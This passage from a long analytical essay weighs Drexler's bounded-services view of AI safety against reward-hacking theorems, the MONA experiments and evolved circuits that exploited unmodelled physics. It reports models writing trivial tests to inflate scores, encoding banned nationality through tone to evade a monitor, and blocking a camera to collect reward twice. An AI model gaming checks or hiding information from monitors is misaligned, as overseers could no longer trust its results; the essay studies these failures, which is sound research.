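In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay from June 2025, Drexler argues that AI systems are becoming specialized again. He describes models that direct other, more specialized models, and he describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialized fields. On this view, even a generalist model has the specialized role of coordinating the others. This answers the complaint that the services model has no place for general systems, but the coordinating model would still need a broad understanding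 of the work it directs.

In another essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025), Drexler argues that training differs greatly from biological evolution and that current systems show "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. If so, a reactor-design service would have no reason to act until a customer asked for a reactor. It would therefore be less likely to pursue its own projects, but a customer's request can still lead to a dangerous design.

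### Tasks that are hard to divide

The services model also requires people to break large tasks into smaller ones. Drexler takes up an example from Nate Soares of MIRI, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the land with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that medical research already consists of many jobs, including modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing proposals and treating patients. Separate systems could do these jobs, and the law and professional rules would still require people to oversee the riskier ones.

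Ngo doubts that every difficult task divides so neatly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he gives the example of writing that essay. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing.

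Ngo objects to requiring that people specify a system's parts, or at least understand what each one does, but not to separate parts as such. Without that requirement, he notes, we could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and the combination would still be as dangerous as any other intelligent agent. He thinks systems that learn their own internal organization will outperform systems that people divide into understandable jobs. He also expects many tasks to require the same basic abilities, which would make it efficient to combine those tasks in one system.

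Ngo sees a dilemma here, because more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. The component that coordinates the others is the most difficult case, because it may need broad knowledge, strong planning and a long time horizon. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this coordinator into bounded services too, so their real disagreement is about how well such a system would perform.

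Engineering is a relatively favourable case for Drexler, because people already divide the design of a reactor among specialists and write down what each part must do. But the parts still affect one another. A thicker shield makes the reactor heavier, which requires a stronger frame and raises the cost. Engineers divide their work partly because no one person can learn everything or work fast enough alone. A large AI system may not share these limits, so the way people organize engineering is weaker evidence of how AI systems will.

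The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in *Book Review* (2019), noted that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to require general intelligence. Drexler would still call a system that did such a task a service, even if it had a broad model of the world and learned as it worked. Alexander also wondered whether intelligence can remain separate from agency, since people and animals learn partly by choosing what to look at, what to read and whom to ask. He suspected that there would be pressure to build agents if services proved less effective.

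A commenter in an online discussion of the report was more sympathetic to Drexler. He asked whether a classifier might improve its results by seizing every other server in its cluster to search for better training settings. He argued that we can't answer this by calling the system a "goal achiever" and have to look at how the algorithm works. Classifiers had kept improving without considering such strategies, and he thought this might continue even if they became superhuman.

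The example supports Drexler as long as the classifier only outputs labels. But developers may also ask an AI agent to improve a classifier and let it run commands on a network. The charge for computing, *k*, could then make the strange plan more attractive, because a scorer that counts only the computing power assigned to the agent would leave out seized servers. The charge discourages theft only if it includes computing power the agent takes from others.

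### A generator that is also a bomb

In Wentworth's scenario, a language model designs a generator that works exactly as requested, and the customer builds it and shares the plans online. Many people now have cheap, clean power, but the design is also easy to turn into a thermonuclear bomb, and nobody can take the plans back once they are public. The customer would have learned of the danger by asking the model, but didn't think to ask. The solution is dangerous even though the model doesn't steal resources or manipulate anyone.

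A bounded objective gives little protection here because, although it gives the model no reason to spread bombs, it also gives it no reason to prevent them unless the score penalizes that kind of harm. The design is also simple and needs few resources, so a penalty on resource use would favour it.

Wentworth concludes that a powerful system is not safe if it relies on its users to ask the right questions. He compares it to an aircraft in which identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear sat side by side. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until the designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Solving such a problem once in the design spares users from having to avoid the mistake every time. If each use of a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous mistake, the probability of at least one in 10,000 independent uses is about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

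A commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* replied that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people learn how accidents happen and build tools to prevent them. If the risk falls fast enough, the total can stay small even if people use the technology forever. For example, if the expected number of disasters is 0.1 in the first year and halves each year, the total over all years is 0.2. However, people learn fastest from small, frequent accidents, and they may get little practice with a danger that first appears when someone publishes an irreversible design.

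Another commenter argued that the scenario is about misuse, because it could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their users intended. On this view, the remedy is to control who can use powerful models and what those models may help with. Such controls could well prevent the disaster, but someone would still have to recognize that the generator design should be restricted, and they couldn't tell that from the customer's request.

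To find such dangers, Drexler's design service would search thoroughly for risks, failure modes and perverse consequences, and report them to users and regulators. A critic doing this search could check whether the reactor would make a good bomb even if the customer never asked. But it would need to know about weapons and spend time on uses the customer never mentioned. Cost-sensitive optimization would remove this kind of knowledge and search from the designer, so developers would have to define the critic's task much more broadly and provide resources for the extra work.

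## Theorems and simulations that vary the action space or the objective

In most real systems, the objective, the available actions and the system's ability change together, so it is hard to tell which one led to a surprising solution. In a theorem or a small simulation, researchers can change one and hold the others fixed. They can also write down exactly what people want, called the *true objective*, and compare it with the *proxy*, the objective they give the system in its place.

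### Adding a strategy while the objective stays the same

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. They use Markov decision processes, standard models in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. Let U(s) be the expected score that the proxy gives a strategy s, and V(s) its expected score on the true objective. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of strategies if the set contains two strategies, s and s′, such that

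U(s) < U(s′) and V(s) > V(s′).

Switching from s to s′ raises the score but makes the result worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the objective includes only the attic. Suppose also that the robot can carry out only the first three strategies in this table.

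| Rooms cleaned | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The proxy is unhackable with those three strategies. It does not distinguish cleaning one room from cleaning two, but no switch among the strategies raises the proxy score while lowering the true one. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also choose to clean both the bedroom and the kitchen. Switching from that strategy to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score by one point and lowers the true score by one. The objective is the same in both cases, so whether it is safe depends on which other strategies are available to the robot.

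This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on the available options, but the new strategy is not harmful. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is as good for the owner as any other strategy in the table. The owner is worse off only if the robot already cleans those rooms and training then moves it to the attic. A robot that starts by doing nothing has no reason to adopt the new strategy along the way, because that strategy scores zero.

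The main theorem covers the set of all stochastic strategies, meaning those that may choose actions at random. On this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every strategy in the same order as the true objective, or if one of the two objectives gives all strategies the same value. The result holds in any environment of the kind the paper studies.

The three strategies that were safe are no longer safe once the robot can choose among them at random. If it has a 75% chance of cleaning the attic and bedroom and a 25% chance of cleaning nothing, its expected proxy score is 0.75 and its expected true score is 1.5. If it switches to cleaning just the attic, its proxy score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 1. Random mixtures can produce expected scores between those of ordinary strategies, and any real difference between the two objectives will reverse the ranking of some pair of mixtures.

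Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even when the strategies are limited to those that score close to the maximum, or to those that are nearly free of randomness.

For a finite set of strategies, by contrast, every true objective has an unhackable proxy that ranks the strategies differently without rating them all equally, as long as at least two of the strategies behave differently. But the theorem does not guarantee that the proxy a designer would naturally write is unhackable. In the house example, if the robot can clean any combination of rooms, asking for a clean attic and bedroom is safe, but asking for only a clean attic is not. Treating all three rooms as equally valuable is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

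Skalse and colleagues conclude that the objective for a narrow task is always hackable when treated as a proxy for human values in general. They infer that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible strategies, limiting optimization, or not optimizing a reward at all.

However, they call their definition "arguably too strict". It makes a dishwashing objective hackable because an agent could in principle solve climate change and score nothing for washing the dishes. The agent is very unlikely to come across that strategy while learning to wash dishes, so this does no harm in practice. The theorem describes pairs of strategies in the reachable set, but it does not determine which strategies an optimizer will find and select, which is the subject of Drexler's argument.

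*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is closer to what Drexler needs. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true objective under a base strategy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking then occurs when optimizing the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base strategy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from 2022 and proves that, under its assumptions, the reward functions it repairs are not hackable in this sense. A bounded service could meet this standard without ranking every possible strategy correctly, as long as it left people no worse off than the ordinary way of doing the job.

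### Omitted variables and unlimited loss

In a discussion on Edge.org, Russell claimed only that variables omitted from the objective "often" take extreme values. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell work out conditions under which this must happen.

In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point a system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The objective includes only some of the attributes.

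If the system settles on a state, every attribute omitted from the objective must be at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimizing.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss has no limit under two further conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, which is typically true when each attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For any level of welfare, optimization will eventually push people below it if the attribute's minimum is low enough.

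Suppose a courier firm's planning program can move staff hours from maintenance to deliveries, and its objective counts only deliveries. Each hour moved adds 1 point. The first hour of lost maintenance takes away 0.25 points from the firm, and each further hour takes away twice as much as the one before. After three hours the firm has gained 3 points and lost 1.75, a net gain of 1.25. After ten hours it has gained 10 points and lost 255.75. If the program controls only three hours of maintenance, it still has a reason to move all three, but it can't go further, so the firm keeps the net gain of 1.25 points.

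A bounded task breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The proof requires that more of a mentioned attribute always raises the score. If the firm wants only two extra deliveries and each takes an hour, moving a third hour does not raise the score. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions Russell's claim for this kind of case. The theorem also assumes that optimization continues indefinitely, which a deadline prevents. A limit on resources, such as letting the program control only three hours, can keep the omitted attributes from falling far.

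A system that breaks the theorem's assumptions escapes the proof of disaster but is not thereby proven safe. A program that gains nothing from a third hour also loses nothing by taking it, because maintenance is still missing from the objective. If it maximizes the probability of completing two deliveries, then like the broomstick it has a reason to take more than it needs, because the extra could raise that probability. A bounded task can also be too large. For example, five extra deliveries would gain 5 points but lose 7.75.

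The paper also analyses remedies, one of which requires the system to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any rise in its score is then a real improvement, even though the objective is incomplete. This is an ideal version of Drexler's penalty on side effects, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to apply when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

Another remedy is for people to revise the objective at regular intervals. Without further assumptions this doesn't help, because the system might sacrifice a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone could react, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Each period does leave people better off if the system doesn't waste resources, if they always choose the attributes that matter most to them at that moment, and if the system changes the world slowly compared with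 how often they revise the objective.

When the two remedies are combined, the objective can include just two attributes at a time, the ones where a change currently matters most and least to people, while the system holds all the others fixed. If people revise the objective regularly, the process converges to the best possible state. An objective can therefore omit almost everything people value and still work well, which is encouraging for Drexler's plan of dividing large projects into small tasks that people review. But people have to know which attributes matter most and least, and the system must not interfere when they change its objective.

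### Larger models and finer control

These theorems do not establish how easily a learning system will find a bad strategy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated environments: motorway traffic, the public response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only part of the environment.

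They mainly varied the neural network's size, changing its number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They then checked their results by varying other aspects of the agents' abilities in single environments.

| What increased | Environment | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | All four | Generally rose | Fell for five of nine proxies |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
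| Training time | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Rate of testing for infection | COVID-19 | No clear change | Fell slightly |

Pan and colleagues varied the action space in their experiment on precision. The agent controls how hard a car accelerates, and they rounded its choice to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, so a smaller step allowed finer adjustments. With the objective and the size of the model unchanged, finer control made the true result worse. Someone monitoring only the proxy would have seen almost no change.

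This experiment directly supports the claim that the available actions matter under a fixed objective, but it covers only one environment and one model size. The additional actions were finer versions of the same control, not a new kind of action such as sending messages to other drivers. Rounding may also affect how easily an agent learns, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the strategies an agent can carry out from those it can find.

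The results on model size separate them better, because a larger network has the same actions available for controlling the car. In one traffic simulation, a car has to join a motorway from a slip road. The true objective includes a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. With smaller models, the car merges and slightly slows the traffic behind it, but with larger models, it stops on the slip road and stays there.

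A made-up example shows why this scores well. Suppose 19 cars are going 30 metres per second. If a twentieth car merges at 20 metres per second and slows the others to 28, the average speed is 27.6. If it stops instead and the others keep going at 30, the average is 28.5. The passengers in the stopped car never arrive, but under the proxy their car is only one slow vehicle among twenty.

Stopping was always possible and takes no unusual knowledge or equipment, but only the larger models adopted it. Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a *phase transition* and found one for four of the nine proxies. An engineer who tested several small models and saw steady results would have had little warning.

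One of these sudden changes occurred in the COVID-19 simulation, where each day the agent can only tighten restrictions, relax them or leave them alone. Over 200 days, three daily choices allow about 10^95 sequences, so a small action space can still contain far too many strategies to check. The larger model imposed restrictions early, before many people were visibly ill, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy counted as a failure because the true objective also included political cost, which the proxy left out. Someone who cared less about that cost might think the larger model had found the better policy.

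In most of the environments, the proxy and true scores were strongly positively correlated, even when optimizing the proxy did harm. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad strategies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller model. Each of their simple detectors did little better than chance, or worse than chance, on at least one task.

The experiments show that more capable agents can find harmful strategies that weaker agents miss, which is the third premise of the argument against relying on narrow objectives. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers chose the flaws. With four of the nine proxies, the true score did not fall as models grew. In Riverraid, larger models that aimed to survive without shooting flew more skilfully and earned more points in the game, although some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the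 level.

They are also a poor test of Drexler's proposal, because none of the objectives was a task that the agent could complete and then stop. Some objectives did include penalties that were too small. Penalizing acceleration too little did no harm, but penalizing lane changes too little led to a sudden fall in the true score. A penalty on the right behavior can therefore still fail if it is too small.

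### Shortening the horizon of optimization

Another experiment shortens the time span of the objective without restricting the agent's actions. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses plans in which an early step prepares a later exploit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total reward over the whole episode. MONA scores each action using only the reward for the current step and an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The agent can still follow a long plan, but training reinforces each step because the overseer expects it to help, not because of its eventual results.

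In the MONA paper's coding environment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. Another model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. For example, thorough and trivial tests might both earn 0.1 points for correctness, while the program earns 0.6 points on the thorough tests or 1 point on the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total, which is 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the tests' own score, which is 0.1 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to make the tests easier.

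Ordinary training led the model to write correct but very simple tests. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. Both models tried strategies with easy tests, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

In the next environment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicts the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical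 English applicant more doubtfully. Changing the nationality on the form greatly reduced this model's accuracy, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera's view can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so the second box would offset 100 extra moves, and the published version allows only 50 moves in total. Drexler's argument requires a penalty to outweigh the gain, and the move penalty here is far too small to discourage the exploit.

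A shorter horizon prevents the exploit without raising the penalty. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. With accurate approval, the agent only needed to look one step ahead to push in a single box as intended. It needed a longer horizon when approval was less accurate, but even with a lot of error, some horizons gave good results without the exploit.

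These results are good evidence for Drexler's side. In the two language-model environments, both methods used the same rewards, and in all three environments the agent could still carry out the exploit. Limiting the period over which training optimized was enough to change the strategy it selected, with no added penalty for trivial tests, hidden messages or a blocked camera.

The alternative is to restrict the actions, for example by fixing the camera where no box can block it. Farquhar and colleagues consider such limits sensible in well-understood settings, such as managing a data centre's workload. They expect the limits to work less well for general computer-use agents, which can usually bring about the same result in many ways. This is close to Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy problem, although here the problem applies to restrictions on actions as well as penalties in the objective.

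MONA lowers performance because it discourages good plans that people don't understand as well as bad plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to leading Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. The loss is not always large. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, a perfectly optimized MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert. But MONA gives up some of the surprising solutions that make search useful, so in 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still usually detect and correct.

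The method also leaves some exploits open. A model can cheat in a single step by writing a program that lists the expected answers to the tests. It can also gain approval by misleading the overseer. A plan with several steps may also succeed by accident, if the first step looks useful for other reasons and the model later has a chance to exploit it.

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging whether a step looks sensible before seeing its results. In a variant of the loan experiment, approval for each rewritten application depended instead on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because this improved the decision. The need to judge steps before seeing their results is awkward for services that are supposed to learn from those results, such as Drexler's design service, which tracks failures.

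Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a learned model as the overseer. He first checked DeepMind's released data, in which the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training. Under MONA with ideal approval, it never exploited the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers that estimated whether an action belonged to intended or exploitative behaviour. In his best run with this learned approval, the agent never exploited the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

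This was a small pilot by an independent researcher, with a single run for most settings. The best run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of exploits may be due to poor training rather than good oversight. With longer training, the agent might learn the task properly or start blocking the camera again.

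## Evolved circuits that used physics their designers had not modeled

The agents in those simulations could exploit only what the programmers had put into them, including bugs. Physical hardware also has properties that nobody specified. In two experiments, researchers used simulated evolution to design electronic circuits for a very small task and tested each candidate on real components. Both searches produced circuits that depended on physical effects engineers normally leave out of their designs. Bostrom uses such examples in *Superintelligence* to show how a search can reach solutions that nobody intended.

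### Telling two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) set out to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Ideally, its output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can reconfigure, and worked with a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours, pass signals between neighbours, or do both. Specifying the settings of all 100 cells took 1,800 bits, which allows 2^1,800, or about 10^542, configurations.

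The task is difficult because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. An engineer would normally time the signal with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor. Thompson provided none of these, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The search started with 50 random configurations. In each generation, the algorithm kept the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents it chose by rank. It usually mixed the bits of two parents, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. The search ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests of five seconds each, and took two to three weeks.

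Each test consisted of ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the circuit's output voltage over each burst. If A is the total of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone and B is the total for the 10 kHz tone, the score was

|k₁A − k₂B| / 10,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. A circuit scores well if its output is high for one tone and low for the other, whichever way round.

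Thompson had to adjust even this small objective. A circuit that copies its input to its output is useless and should score zero, but when he set both constants to 1, small measurement effects gave such circuits a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. He had to calibrate the constants to remove this advantage. An earlier measure, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed because it didn't reward very small improvements.

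The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 working cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, but fixing them still made the circuit worse. In one corner, fixing such a cell caused stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Elsewhere, fixing a single cell badly disrupted the circuit, although the value it computed was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

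The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip from about 31°C to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. Moving the configuration to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and performance also fell on a different chip of the same type.

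These failures were partial, and the one caused by moving the circuit to another part of the chip was easy to repair. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

The unmodeled degree of freedom was the analogue behaviour of the cells, including their effects on parts of the circuit they had no wires to. Each cell is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input. Digital designers can treat it as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1 only because they follow certain rules. Thompson left these rules out because he wanted evolution to use whatever the silicon could do, so he had reason to expect something unusual, even if he didn't know what. The circuit also did what he wanted, so this was not specification gaming.

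Thompson could list the whole action space of 1,800 bits. Every internal connection ran in only one direction, so he also knew that no setting could damage the chip, and none did. But he could not tell from a complete list of settings what each configuration would do. The courier firm had the same problem with an approved road that ran past a school.

### An oscillator that became a radio

Thompson's circuit did its task in a strange way, but *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which some circuits scored well without doing their task at all. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to fit on a chip, so he wanted to do without one. He used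 a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in a great many ways.

For any output above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, f_target is 25 kHz and *k* is a constant. The equipment took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies it recorded. Their ratio is close to 1 for a steady signal. The first term rewards a strong output even if it is only noise. Layzell included it because a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate, so without this term evolution had nothing to build on.

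In 10 of the 20 runs, the final circuit oscillated within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and changed frequency rapidly. These circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and the signals stayed stable enough during the 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. For instance, a received signal that averaged 24 kHz with a frequency ratio of 0.9 would earn 0.9 × 24 = 21.6 times *k* from the second term, compared with 25 times *k* for a perfect oscillator.

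A radio receiver of this kind needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current from the weak signal. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance, or resistance to alternating current, of at least 100 million ohms. The transistors then amplified the signal. In many of these circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone's hand came near the board, which confirmed the high impedance.

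The designers had not modeled the board's ability to pick up signals from the room, although Layzell had anticipated one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply. He scored output below 60 Hz only on its strength, so a circuit could not earn points for frequency by picking up the hum. This rule did not cover the higher-frequency radio signals from the computers. The case resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, except that Layzell had excluded the hum in advance rather than after a failure.

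Other circuits depended on nearby equipment. Some stopped oscillating when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and they stopped working without it.

A simulation would have excluded the radio because the programmer has to specify how each outside influence affects the components. Programmers include only the influences they consider relevant, since the simulation would otherwise take too long to run. Someone simulating ten transistors would be unlikely to add the computers across the room. Bird and Layzell argue that this makes it practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new kind of sensor. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed its own sensors in a comparable way, Gordon Pask's electrochemical "ear" of 1958. Metal threads grew through a solution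 until the device could distinguish two tones.

Both experiments are a problem for Drexler's argument that strange plans tend to require a model of things unrelated to the task. Neither search contained a model of radio waves or of coupling between cells. The algorithm made random changes and kept what scored well on real hardware, where these physical effects could influence the score. His argument therefore applies better to a system that plans with an internal model than to one that learns by trial and error on real equipment. Penalizing the number of components would not have prevented Thompson's result either, because his circuit used so few.

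But these circuits had only small effects. The score depended only on a brief measurement of the output, so affecting anything else in the laboratory would not have improved a circuit's score. Drexler expects this of a bounded task, although a circuit of ten transistors could not have done much harm under any objective.

### What it costs to rule such circuits out

Simulation removes surprises that depend on real physics, but evolved designs can still be surprising in other ways. *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley's review of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which Thompson evolved an oscillator from simulated logic gates. The circuit had no significant modules and relied on methods that human designers would not have used. A design can also exploit errors in the simulation. For example, a reactor design may work in a simulation that assumes perfect welds but fail when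 built with real ones.

Another remedy is a clocked design, in which the circuit waits for every gate to settle before using its output. This would have excluded the analogue timing in Thompson's circuit. Gordon and Bentley note that digital circuits tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation. Thompson thought a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon for the tone task, but he accepted that a genius might prove him wrong. *Explorations in design space* (1999) compares robot controllers that evolved with and without orthodox design rules. The controllers that evolved without the rules used extra capabilities of the hardware.

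Gordon and Bentley describe how researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory prohibited feedback, meaning any path by which a gate's output could later affect its own input. The circuits then behaved the same in simulation and in hardware, apart from a short delay. This rule would have excluded Thompson's circuit, which had many feedback paths.

Thompson preferred to change the tests. In 1996, he proposed scoring each configuration on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly on the others. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would not take longer.

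According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, tested circuits under a range of conditions and provided a 6 MHz clock signal that the evolving circuits could use but did not have to. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly, so the design worked as digital logic even though no rule required it to.

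This result is encouraging for people who want to steer a search through its objective. The clock made more circuits reachable, and the wider tests changed which ones scored well. Because the experiment introduced both changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The design was still unusual, with many brief signals passing between its gates in simulation. This led Thompson to suggest that evolution can find digital circuits that human designers would not consider.

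Testing the circuit on more boards might not have revealed that it was acting as a radio. Ten boards in the same laboratory could all have picked up signals from the same computers. To find that the circuit relied on those signals, Layzell would have had to move the boards, shield them or switch the computers off. Testers have to vary the condition that a circuit depends on, which is difficult when they don't know what it is.

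Researchers cannot test large circuits on every possible input. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 binary inputs. At a million tests a second, trying every combination once would take about 38 billion years. Testing only some of the combinations can fail even on small problems. In one experiment Gordon and Bentley describe, researchers tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, which has only 64 possible inputs. When they scored the circuits on a subset of these, evolution did not find a general solution, even if the subset changed every generation.

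### Ninety stories without a base rate

Thompson's circuit and the evolved radio are well documented, but researchers have many other stories of searches that surprised them. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for such stories on mailing lists for researchers who simulate evolution. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to machine learning as a whole, with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. They looked for surprises that occurred while researchers were studying something else, and mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will manipulate or threaten people. Their anecdotes are therefore better evidence about ordinary research than a set of staged tests would be.

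A single reliable case refutes the claim that a small objective rules out unforeseen solutions, but it does not show how often they occur. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless say that the variety of their anecdotes shows how "common and widespread" surprises are, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace" in modern AI. To support a claim about frequency, we would also need to know how many searches behaved as expected, and neither collection includes that number. Ninety stories would mean a surprise in one experiment in ten if they came from 900 experiments, but only one in 10,000 if they came from 900,000.

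Surprising results could be more or less common than the stories suggest. Researchers are more likely to remember and submit a strange result than an ordinary one. But Lehman and colleagues point out that most surprises never reach publication, because researchers treat them as bugs and fix them. Surprise also depends on what the researcher expected. Readers who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so they may dismiss cases that were hard to foresee.

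Even an accurate rate of surprises would include successes as well as failures. Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes into four groups: badly specified scores, exploited bugs, results that exceeded expectations, and solutions that resembled those in nature. The last two can be good news for the researcher. Dharna and colleagues also include programs that discovered excellent new strategies in games. Thompson's circuit would count as a surprise in any such collection, but it did its task, unlike the radio.

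Bird and Layzell report that 10 of their 20 runs produced the oscillator Layzell wanted, but this success rate comes from one board and one score. They do not report how many of the other ten runs produced radios. Researchers can measure such rates more directly when they record every attempt, as in recent tests of coding agents.

Dharna and colleagues think foundation models can make the old failures worse, but they also argue that the surprising solutions this kind of search finds can speed up science if researchers use well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human judgement. For example, algorithms have proposed physics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed.

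Their emphasis on scope is close to Drexler's view, but they do not rely on it alone. Layzell's objective was already narrow, yet it gave high scores to circuits that did not oscillate properly. The researchers discovered this only when they examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, which was not part of the scoring.

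## Go and chess programs, and a language model playing chess on a computer

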